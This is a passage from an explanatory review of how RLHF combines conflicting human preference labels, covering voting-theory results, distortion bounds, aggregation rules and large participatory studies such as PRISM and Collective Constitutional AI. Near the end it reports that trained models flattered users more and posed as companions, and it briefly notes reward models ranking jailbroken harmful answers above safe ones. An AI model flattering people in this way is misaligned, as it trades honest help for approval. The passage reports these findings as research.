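Repeating questions would be a fairer test than measuring the spread of scores. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that the cheapest version would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. This would be good value for estimating how consistent a whole pool of labellers is, but it is less suitable for deciding whom to dismiss, because each person would answer as few as 15 to 20 repeats. Someone who is truly consistent 75 per cent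 of the time could easily score anywhere between 55 and 95 per cent on 20 repeats. The test would also miss a labeller under the same strain both times.

Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether filtering or reweighting labels based on such checks produces better reward models. Some of their other suggestions would discard less of the data. Designers could let labellers answer "unsure" without penalty and, as Coyne also recommends, ask about separate qualities instead of overall merit. A labeller could then record that the warm reply to the panicking speaker is kinder and the brisk one more useful, and the designers would have to decide how much each quality counts.

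## What theory says about combining labels that conflict

Even after designers remove careless answers, labellers may still consistently want different things. Designers who fit one reward to everyone's answers treat the labellers as if they were one person. Theorists have worked out whose preferences that reward reflects, using an answer from the study of elections.

### Fitting a reward as a way of counting votes

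Suppose labellers see three replies to the speaker who is panicking about a presentation. A is the warm reply, C is the brisk one, and B opens with one kind sentence before giving the same advice as C. Of every 100 labellers, 60 rank the replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and the designers show every pair equally often.

An output's *Borda score* is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent of those with C, so it scores 0.6. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its score is the average, 0.7. C wins 40 per cent against A and none against B, so it scores 0.2.

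A Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs in exactly this order, so B gets the highest reward even though 60 per cent of labellers prefer A to it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) stated this theorem for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

The proof is short. When the fit is as good as it can be, no small change to a single score improves it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens only when each output's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its win rate in the data. If r(X) is the score of output X, then

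Borda score of X = average over outputs Z of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Z)))

Comparing an output with itself counts as half a win here, which doesn't change the order in the example. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(X) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, opponents drawn at random from one set of candidates, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

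In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. They imply that A beats B 42 per cent of the time and C 78 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent for both. The two errors cancel in A's average win rate, which is all the fit has to match.

There is a good case for B because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable options over those backed by a narrow majority, and report the standard criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A weak drift penalty can then turn a slight preference for B into a strong one. With β at 0.1, a model that starts out writing A and B equally often would end up writing B about 21 times as often as A.

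### How cleaning and sampling change the winner

Some designers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the rewards. A wins both its contests, so A now gets the highest reward. This amounts to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. The vote replaces the compromise with the majority's favourite, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments reduce their labels to majority votes in this way and treat the size of each majority as noise.

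Dropping C has the same effect, because A beats B by 60 to 40 when they are the only candidates. C is nobody's first choice and the system might never produce it, but including it among the candidates changes which of the other two wins. B beats A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the outputs that designers sample for comparison, and that share may depend only on what the model that generated them tends to write.

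Near-duplicate replies also change the shares. Suppose the model generates three paraphrases of B, and labellers are indifferent between B and its copies. C's share falls from a third to a sixth, and A moves ahead of B, which was winning before the paraphrases were added. Nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common, because a language model tends to give the same few answers in slightly different words. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which weights each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Copies then share a weight between them.

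To use this remedy, designers have to specify how far apart two replies are. B and C give the same advice and differ by one kind sentence. Someone who cares mainly about the advice might call them copies, but the kind sentence may matter most to someone in distress.

Although these technical decisions are not framed in terms of values, together they settle whether 60 people's first choice should beat a reply that everybody finds acceptable. Designers make this value judgment even when they choose a sampling method for convenience.

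### Rewards that contradict everyone

The discussion so far has assumed that each reply could have any score. A real reward model also has to score replies that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features that many replies share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that the Bradley–Terry fit, and a broad family of similar methods, can rank one reply above another even though every labeller prefers the second, a mistake that every standard voting rule avoids.

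Suppose, for example, that replies differ only in warmth and detail. For 60 of 100 labellers, each unit of warmth lowers a reply's score by 1 point and each unit of detail raises it by 3. For the other 40, each unit of warmth raises the score by 1 point and each unit of detail lowers it by 1. Reply Y has 0.2 more units of warmth and 0.1 more units of detail than reply Z. The 60 put Y ahead by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the 40 put it ahead by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so everyone prefers Y.

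But most of the comparisons are between replies that differ by one unit in either warmth or detail, not both. When warmth differs, 40 per cent of answers favour the warmer reply, and when detail differs, 60 per cent favour the more detailed one. Even if one comparison in twenty is between Y and Z, the best-fitting weights are about −0.36 for warmth and 0.43 for detail, and Z scores 0.03 higher than Y. These weights correctly show that most people dislike warmth, but they overstate that dislike relative to people's liking for detail.

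The linear model is a simplification, since developers often train the features as well as the weights, but Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure to richer reward models. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues restored the guarantee by adapting a different voting rule to the linear setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that, on synthetic and real preferences, contradicted unanimous pools and pairwise majorities less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model did. These repairs seem worth having, since hardly anyone would defend a reward that contradicts every labeller. The disputes about A and B are harder because there is a case for each side.

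### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

A more flexible reward model avoids the mistake about Y and Z, but no reward model can fit majority preferences that form a circle. Suppose a third of labellers rank the replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-to-one majority needs a gap of ln 2 between the scores, so the gaps around the circle would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But the differences between any three scores, taken in a circle, always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either reply being preferred in every pair.

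*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that richer features can both help and hurt a reward model. A model with crude features cannot distinguish some replies, so it misses real preferences between them. Richer features let it distinguish them, but also give it more comparisons to reconcile, some of which may form cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, including people's preferences about jokes and sushi, an intermediate level of richness often gave the best fit.

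Cycles also underlie the best-known theorem in the field. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He required that if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B. He also required that the group's order of A and B depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they rank C. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

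Borda's rule breaks the condition about C: in the example, dropping C reversed the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair satisfies the condition but may produce a cycle rather than a ranking. No rule for rankings avoids all such faults, so designers have to decide which one they can tolerate.

The theorem covers only rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and real disagreements may be more orderly. If replies lie on a line from warm to brisk and everyone likes a reply less the further it is from their favourite point, majority voting never leads to a strict cycle. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. A designer who knows how strongly people feel has more to go on, as long as she can justify comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's. The theorem doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad or, as people sometimes assume, that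 no AI system can reflect the values of a divided population.

### What the votes leave out

Borda's rule does not directly account for strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rule replaces the value a person places on an output with the share of alternatives she ranks below it. In the A, B, C example, this is like assuming everybody values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. The average values of A, B and C are then 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the same as their Borda scores.

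The actual values could be quite different. Suppose the 60 value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the 40 value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. The rankings are the same as before, so the error-free answers are too. But A is now worth 0.92 on average and B only 0.46, so by training the system to write B, the designers have provided half the value they could have.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss by a method's *distortion*:

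distortion = average value of the best possible policy ÷ average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case

Every person's values lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where the loss would matter. A company builds a chatbot to help school students apply to university and asks its users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families in the US pay for university. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less.

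Suppose 20 of 100 students value the grant information at 1 and other content at 0, while the other 80 value the grant information at 0 and other content at 0.1. The grant information is worth 0.20 on average and other content 0.08. But if every student chooses the content they value more, the grant information loses by 80 votes to 20.

Mistakes would help here. Suppose students choose according to the formula for noisy choices, with a reliability k of 5. The 20 pick the grant information more than 99 per cent of the time. The 80 don't care much, so they pick it 38 per cent of the time. Overall, it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The designers now see a tie, which is better than a heavy defeat, but the grant information is worth two and a half times as much as the other option.

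Gölz and colleagues use this kind of case to prove a limit. If each person answers only one question, then however many people take part, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−k) ÷ (1 − e^−k)

When k is 5, this is about 2.5. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the paper proves only that the worst case is above the minimum and at most the square of that number, about 6.4.

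With the penalty, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k. It can become this large when the compared outputs differ from those the policy is likely to write. Suppose the comparisons came from an old model that often wrote C, and the new policy starts from a model that almost never does. The penalty keeps the policy away from C, so it can effectively choose only between A and B. The reward is still higher for B because B did so well against C. If the two outputs in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared outputs come from the policy's own starting model.

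These are worst cases, so a designer cannot use them to estimate what she is likely to lose on ordinary requests. Using the measure also involves a moral position, because averaging gives a 1 the same weight for a student who needs a grant as for one who is mildly bored by the subject.

Asking each person a second question recovers some of the lost information. Suppose every student compares the grant information with two other pieces of content, choosing independently each time. If everyone were indifferent, 25 per cent would pick the grant information both times. In the divided group, 31 per cent do, because the 20 pick it almost every time. With one answer each, the designers could not have told these populations apart. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in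 a population. The designers could then pursue any goal, including one that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise do badly.

Many labellers already answer hundreds of questions, so designers may only need to record who gave which answer. The usual fitting method pools the answers and ignores which ones came from the same person.

### Other ways to combine the answers

Designers have many alternatives to the standard fit. The table shows how several rules would combine the rankings of the 60 labellers who rank A, B, C and the 40 who rank B, C, A.

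| Rule | Reply the system gives | What the rule gives priority to |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit to all answers | B | High average rank among the candidates |
| Majority vote on each pair, then fit | A | The larger side in each pair |
| Maximal lottery | A | The larger side, with a random choice if majorities form a cycle |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B, if values are evenly spaced | The group that gets least |
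| Random dictatorship | A for 60% of requests, B for 40% | An equal chance for each person |
| One reward per person | A for 60 users, B for 40 | The wishes of whoever is asking |

*Maximal lotteries* assign probabilities to replies instead of selecting a single winner, so that no other mixture of replies would beat the result in more than half of comparisons. When one reply beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. When the preferences of the three equal-sized groups form a cycle, each reply gets a third. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the idea to a whole policy. Without using a single score, it trains the policy against versions of itself, aiming for one that no other policy would beat more than half the time.

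Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, whichever pairs the designers sample and however strong the penalty. This is a strong argument for choosing it over RLHF if designers care about average value in the worst case. But a minority's preferences can still have no effect on the result. If 51 per cent of people prefer A to everything else and nobody makes mistakes, everyone gets A. In the grant example with error-free answers, the 20 students would never see the information they need.

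Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. The range is wider where people seem to disagree more. Designers can then review the disputed replies themselves, or train the system to avoid any reply whose range extends very low.

They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements without marking which was which. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. One version of the distributional model did so 32 per cent of the time when the researchers used its average score, but only 13 per cent when they used the bottom 1 per cent of its range. This version predicted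 which ordinary replies people would find more helpful 66 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

The method also detected the conflict without help. When one version learned from the mixed comparisons, it attributed 47 per cent of the variation in scores to information missing from the data, compared with 11 per cent for the helpfulness data and 23 per cent for the harmlessness data. This is encouraging, but the conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different values, and the researchers tested reward models, not finished chatbots. The estimated ranges also depend on assumptions, because comparisons of pairs alone cannot determine them. Finally, scoring a reply by the bottom of its range gives a great deal of power to whoever likes it least, which is more appropriate when a user asks for dangerous instructions than when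 a user asks for a joke.

Other designers might want to protect the group that does worst. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to maximise the lowest value that any labeller or group receives. In the grant example, it would mix the two kinds of content so that rich and poor students gained equally. With the values above, it would show the grant information only about 9 per cent of the time, because the 80 rich students gain so little from anything that they need much more of the other content to gain as much as the poor students. The method therefore helps people who are hard to please, who may not be the people in need. It also requires designers to decide what counts as a group and to compare one group's gains with another's.

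Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a middle course. They start from an estimate of each person's preferences and look for the policy with the highest total value, subject to a limit on how much it may harm any person or group. Protecting the worst-off is a special case. The method makes the trade-off between total value and harm explicit, but someone still has to choose the limit. It also assumes that everyone's values are weighted sums of the same features. They illustrate the results with human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems (thought experiments about whom to save).

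In *jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tasks such as spotting toxic comments, a model learns to predict how each labeller would judge an item. The designers then choose the makeup of a jury, and the system follows the verdict the model predicts for it. The grant information would win if low-income students held seven of the twelve seats, but lose if they held two, in proportion to their numbers. The method does not determine which jury is right, but it lets outsiders see and dispute the jury's composition, which they cannot easily do when it depends on who happened to sign up for labelling work.

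Designers could also avoid much of the conflict by learning one reward per person. Few people would answer enough questions to train a separate model, so these methods describe each user by a few numbers estimated from a handful of choices. Students who need grants would then hear about them and the rest would not. This approach looks best for matters of taste, such as how much comfort a nervous speaker wants. It works less well when a reply affects someone else. A landlord's personal reward would not include his tenant's wishes, and a personal reward that favours dangerous instructions would not justify providing them. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised systems may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

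### Labellers who misreport to gain influence

All these methods assume that people answer honestly, but a labeller who understands the rule may get a result they prefer by lying. In the A, B, C example, the 60 who want A could claim to prefer C to B. B would then win only 40 per cent of its comparisons with C, its Borda score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would win with 0.6. A would still win if just over a third of the 60 lied.

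Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can do great damage when a method adds up everyone's estimated values. In their example, one labeller disagrees with all the others and pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. The method then chooses a policy that is almost worthless to the group. They also show that labellers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF.

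A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than a tenth of the best possible average value with ten labellers, or a hundredth with a hundred. They use a classic result about voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that strategyproof rules must follow one person's wishes or restrict the choice to two options.

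Random dictatorship is strategyproof because the system answers each request as one randomly chosen person would want. That person has no reason to lie, and nobody else's answers count. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can achieve the same effect on average. Random dictatorship gives minorities their share of the outcomes, but it passes over compromises. Even if everybody thought B nearly as good as their favourite, the 60 would never choose it.

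Kleine Buening and colleagues tolerate a small incentive for labellers to lie. They estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median for each feature. If three labellers give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third claims a weight of 30, whereas the average would rise from 2 to 11. Under certain assumptions about the data and the available policies, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeller answers more questions, and the learned policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and answers both increase. But the median would also stay at 2 if the third labeller's true weight were 30, so the method limits the influence of real need as much as that of exaggeration.

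Few paid labellers probably lie strategically today. They don't see one another's answers, they rarely know how the designers will use their own, and their pay depends on finishing tasks. The risk would grow if companies invited the public to take part, because campaigners could coordinate their answers. Each labeller also has more influence when the pool is small, as happened when a few prolific workers produced most of Anthropic's early data.

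### How often the choice of rule matters

Theory partly supports a designer who thinks she needn't worry about voting theory because people agree about most prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if disagreement behaves like random noise that affects every output equally, the standard fit ranks outputs by their average value, as she would want. Even a divided pool may not cause trouble. If 70 labellers in 100 had ranked the replies A, B, C, A would have won under both the standard fit and a majority vote. In this example, the two rules pick different winners only when A's majority is smaller than two-thirds.

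The studies of labels give her some support too. Length and layout were among the most common causes of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues examined, and a poor compromise about bullet points does little harm. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result that RLHF respects majorities when a single person labels each comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "majority" on each comparison is then whichever labeller happened to get it.

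By contrast, Dong and colleagues cite a proof that, under general preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of labellers grows. But one cycle among thousands of mediocre replies would hardly matter, so the proof is little help in predicting the replies a system is likely to give.

The designer counts prompts but ignores what is at stake in them, which weakens the argument. Questions about grants might make up one request in a thousand to the university chatbot, but for some students they would be the most important ones. Disagreement about some replies can also cause errors on others. In the example of Y and Z, it led the reward model to misrank a pair on which everyone agreed.

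She is probably right about most everyday requests and wrong about the contested ones, but she cannot learn from theorems how many requests fall into each group. A developer that recorded who gave each answer could find out at moderate cost by fitting one reward to the raw answers and another to the majority votes, training a policy on each, and having people read the replies that differ.

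## Trials with wider and more varied groups of labellers

A rule for combining labels can only count the wishes of people who supplied labels. Since 2023, academic researchers and three AI companies have tried consulting much larger and more varied groups than the 40 or so contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data. This may change little if the new labellers want the same things as the old ones, or if the designers discard what they say.

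### Different people pick different models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers found them through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. The UK and US samples had 300 people each and roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 people came from 33 separate national studies.

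Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on what made a reply good, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had instructed their labellers in 2022.

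The researchers used these scores to rank the 21 models from 2023 or earlier that had written the replies, not to train a model. The ranking depended on whose scores they counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when they counted only US participants, a small version of Meta's Llama fell seven with only participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven with only participants from Africa.

Some of this movement is noise. When the researchers drew 100 people at random, the ten leading models came out almost level. The regional samples cannot have been large, since 900 people covered everywhere outside the UK and the US. The subject of conversation also mattered. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. People from different backgrounds raised somewhat different subjects. Participants in the US, for instance, asked about abortion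 more than those in any other region. But even when participants asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, they disagreed about the replies.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people pick one model for everybody. They drew small groups from the US sample, gave each group's favourite model to the whole sample, and checked how much people liked it. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others disliked. Groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than groups of 100 people drawn regardless of gender. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose better for the population on average than representative groups did, but worse for non-white participants.

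When the most popular model appeared beside three others, people chose its reply first 45 per cent of the time. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but in most cases people still preferred a different reply.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly tested what happens when developers train a model on a different group's judgements, which choosing among finished models does not show. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics. Each person rated five replies on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filtering,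 so they contained plenty of objectionable material.

Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores. People within each group also disagreed with one another a lot.

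The researchers then trained seven language models on each group's ratings separately, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results. They tested several technical choices in the same way. The table gives the gap each choice produced, in percentage points.

| What the researchers varied | Options compared | Quality scored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
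| Raters' politics | Liberal or conservative | Emotional awareness | 4.9 |
| Raters' ethnicity | White or Black | Emotional awareness | 4.6 |
| Raters' gender | Women or men | Toxicity | 3.5 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | Toxicity | 4.4 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating or a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating or unanimous ones only | Toxicity | 20.3 |
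| Training method | DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 13.9 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that scores several replies to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

Changing the group of raters moved the scores about as much as changing the rating scale did, and much less than the other choices did. But a gap between groups matters more when training has a small overall effect. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 8.3 points, so the 4.9-point gap between training on liberals' ratings and training on conservatives' ratings is more than half of that gain. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, and the gap between training on women's ratings and training on men's is about a seventh of that.

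Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies than White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Perhaps generous raters mark fewer replies as poor, so training has less to correct. The scoring by GPT-4o-mini could also be responsible. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but if its standard for emotional awareness was closer to that of the White raters, a model that served Black raters well would score lower as a result. Ali and colleagues did not ask either group to judge the finished models.

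Their result on disagreement also has more than one possible cause. Keeping every rating gives a model 5,475 labels for 1,761 replies, while a majority vote leaves at most one label per reply, so part of the 8.4-point gap could come from having more data. More data can't explain the whole gap, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per reply and reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all. An average still reflects a strong objection from one rater in three, which a majority vote deletes. Designers who recruit a varied pool and then take majority votes may therefore lose much of the information they paid to collect.

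Chua and colleagues looked for the same kind of loss among their 20 Malaysian participants, chosen to cover the main ethnic groups and ages from 18 to over 65. A majority approved of the reply in position C for 73 of the 107 prompts, but it was the single winner for only 14. Ties probably exaggerate this contrast, because the researchers seem to have broken them in favour of the reply in position A. That reply won 57 prompts and the one in position B only 36, although participants approved of B slightly more often overall.

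### Replies too alike to choose between

Labellers can express a difference in values only if the replies they compare differ in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, found that the replies often don't differ in this way.

The researchers first had YouGov, a polling company, survey 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples representative of each country by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and picked one of four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the replies to reflect different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default reply. Most of the differences in values were along two scales that political scientists developed from the World Values Survey. One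 runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both scales, although the typical person was near the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English replies were almost all secular and leaned towards self-expression. Only 41 per cent of the people surveyed fell within that range.

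Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One labeller would like a reply that draws on the person's faith, and another would prefer a secular reply about giving oneself time to heal. When the researchers sampled four replies in the usual way, the set contained a traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time on average, and one that reflected survival values 30 per cent of the time. The religious labeller would usually have had to choose among four secular replies, and her choice would have shown little more than which wording she preferred. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help.

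To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write all four replies together and make them represent diverse values, instead of sampling each reply independently. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of reply makes a similar one less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60 per cent and the share with a survival reply to 53 per cent, though the prompt named neither value.

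To test whether deliberately varied replies helped with training, the researchers reused PRISM's prompts. A judge based on GPT-4o picked whichever reply was closer to a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary replies, the trained models beat the original model only about half the time, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied replies from a single model, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

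This is good evidence that models could not have learned these values from earlier datasets, whoever the labellers were. It is weaker evidence about what a model would learn from a real public, because the GPT-4o judge applied one value at a time, always consistently, and also graded the finished models. A real pool includes people with opposing preferences, so once varied replies reveal those differences, designers have to decide how to combine the preferences.

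Meta then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta hired the labellers through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, and the typical labeller took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Researchers can therefore see how people disagree on a single question and what one person prefers across many. Meta made the data public, so the labellers have no control over how any developer combines their answers.

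### PRISM's participants return

Two years after the original study, 530 of PRISM's participants came back to judge models trained on their ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM's data to train two versions of a small Llama model. One learned from everybody's pooled ratings. The other also learned a short code for each participant, so that it could adapt to that person. A third model received a written description of the participant in its instructions. Participants talked to these three and to the original Llama without knowing which was which.

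On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. They rated the model with the written description 3.6 points below the original. Adapting to the individual therefore added only about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled ratings.

Part of this apparent success for a varied pool came from longer replies. The two trained models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would pick a reply, so 49 extra characters would correspond to about 1.25 times the odds. The pooled model's actual advantage on first replies was 1.31 times the odds. When Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the pooled model's lead shrank sharply, while the personalised model kept a significant lead.

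The trained models also flattered people more and presented themselves more as companions. Participants rated both traits more highly, even after the researchers allowed for length. People from 52 countries can evidently share a liking for flattery, and recruiting more of them would not remove it.

The experiment cannot show how much the pool's variety mattered, because the researchers did not train a model on an equally large set of ratings from a narrow group. Such a model might have gained just as much by writing longer replies.

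The researchers also tested a cheaper way to widen a pool, using GPT-4o to simulate participants. They gave it each person's profile and the conversations that person had read. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models except that it swapped the top two. But it identified a person's favourite model only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time. Simulated participants may be good enough to predict average preferences, but the people with the most reason to object to being simulated are those whose preferences differ from the average.

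### Principles written by members of the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public for rules instead of ratings. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced on age, gender, income and region but not on race, which the company's system did not cover. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to get them started, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

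Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements. The irrelevant statements included demands that training on principles could not meet, such as for the AI to report illegal activity or keep up with current events.

The researchers could have kept every statement that most people supported. Instead, Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one of 708 people and one of 386 (slightly more in total than the reported number of participants). Each statement then received a score:

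group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the threshold at 0.723, which a statement would reach with 85 per cent support in both groups. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one would score 0.57 and fail, despite 83 per cent support overall. A statement supported by 75 per cent of the larger group and 97 per cent of the smaller one would have the same overall support, but would score 0.73 and pass.

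*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses the objection, since no statement could pass without at least 72 per cent support in each group. But it protects only minorities large and distinct enough for the software to detect. If 5 per cent of voters, spread evenly across both groups, opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90. The rule also excludes most questions that divide the public, so the finished principles give the least guidance on the subjects where participants needed a decision.

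Huang and colleagues trained one model on principles from the public and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine subjects, and the two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to recast the question in positive terms where the other refused.

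These differences show that the text of the principles affected the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed them. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. Lower bias also doesn't show that members of the public write better principles, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same ones. The public supplied the ideas and the votes, while the researchers decided who could take part, which statements to remove, how to score the rest, what cutoff to use and how to word the final principles.

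### Rankings checked against the Model Spec

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI checked whether people agreed with its Model Spec, the document about how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third in the US. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. OpenAI had three of the replies written to express different realistic opinions and added a standard one from its model GPT-4o, much as Meta had mixed deliberately varied replies with a default.

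Participants never read the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to it, and people agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were more common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the Spec. The model could therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure support for the document alone. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the document.

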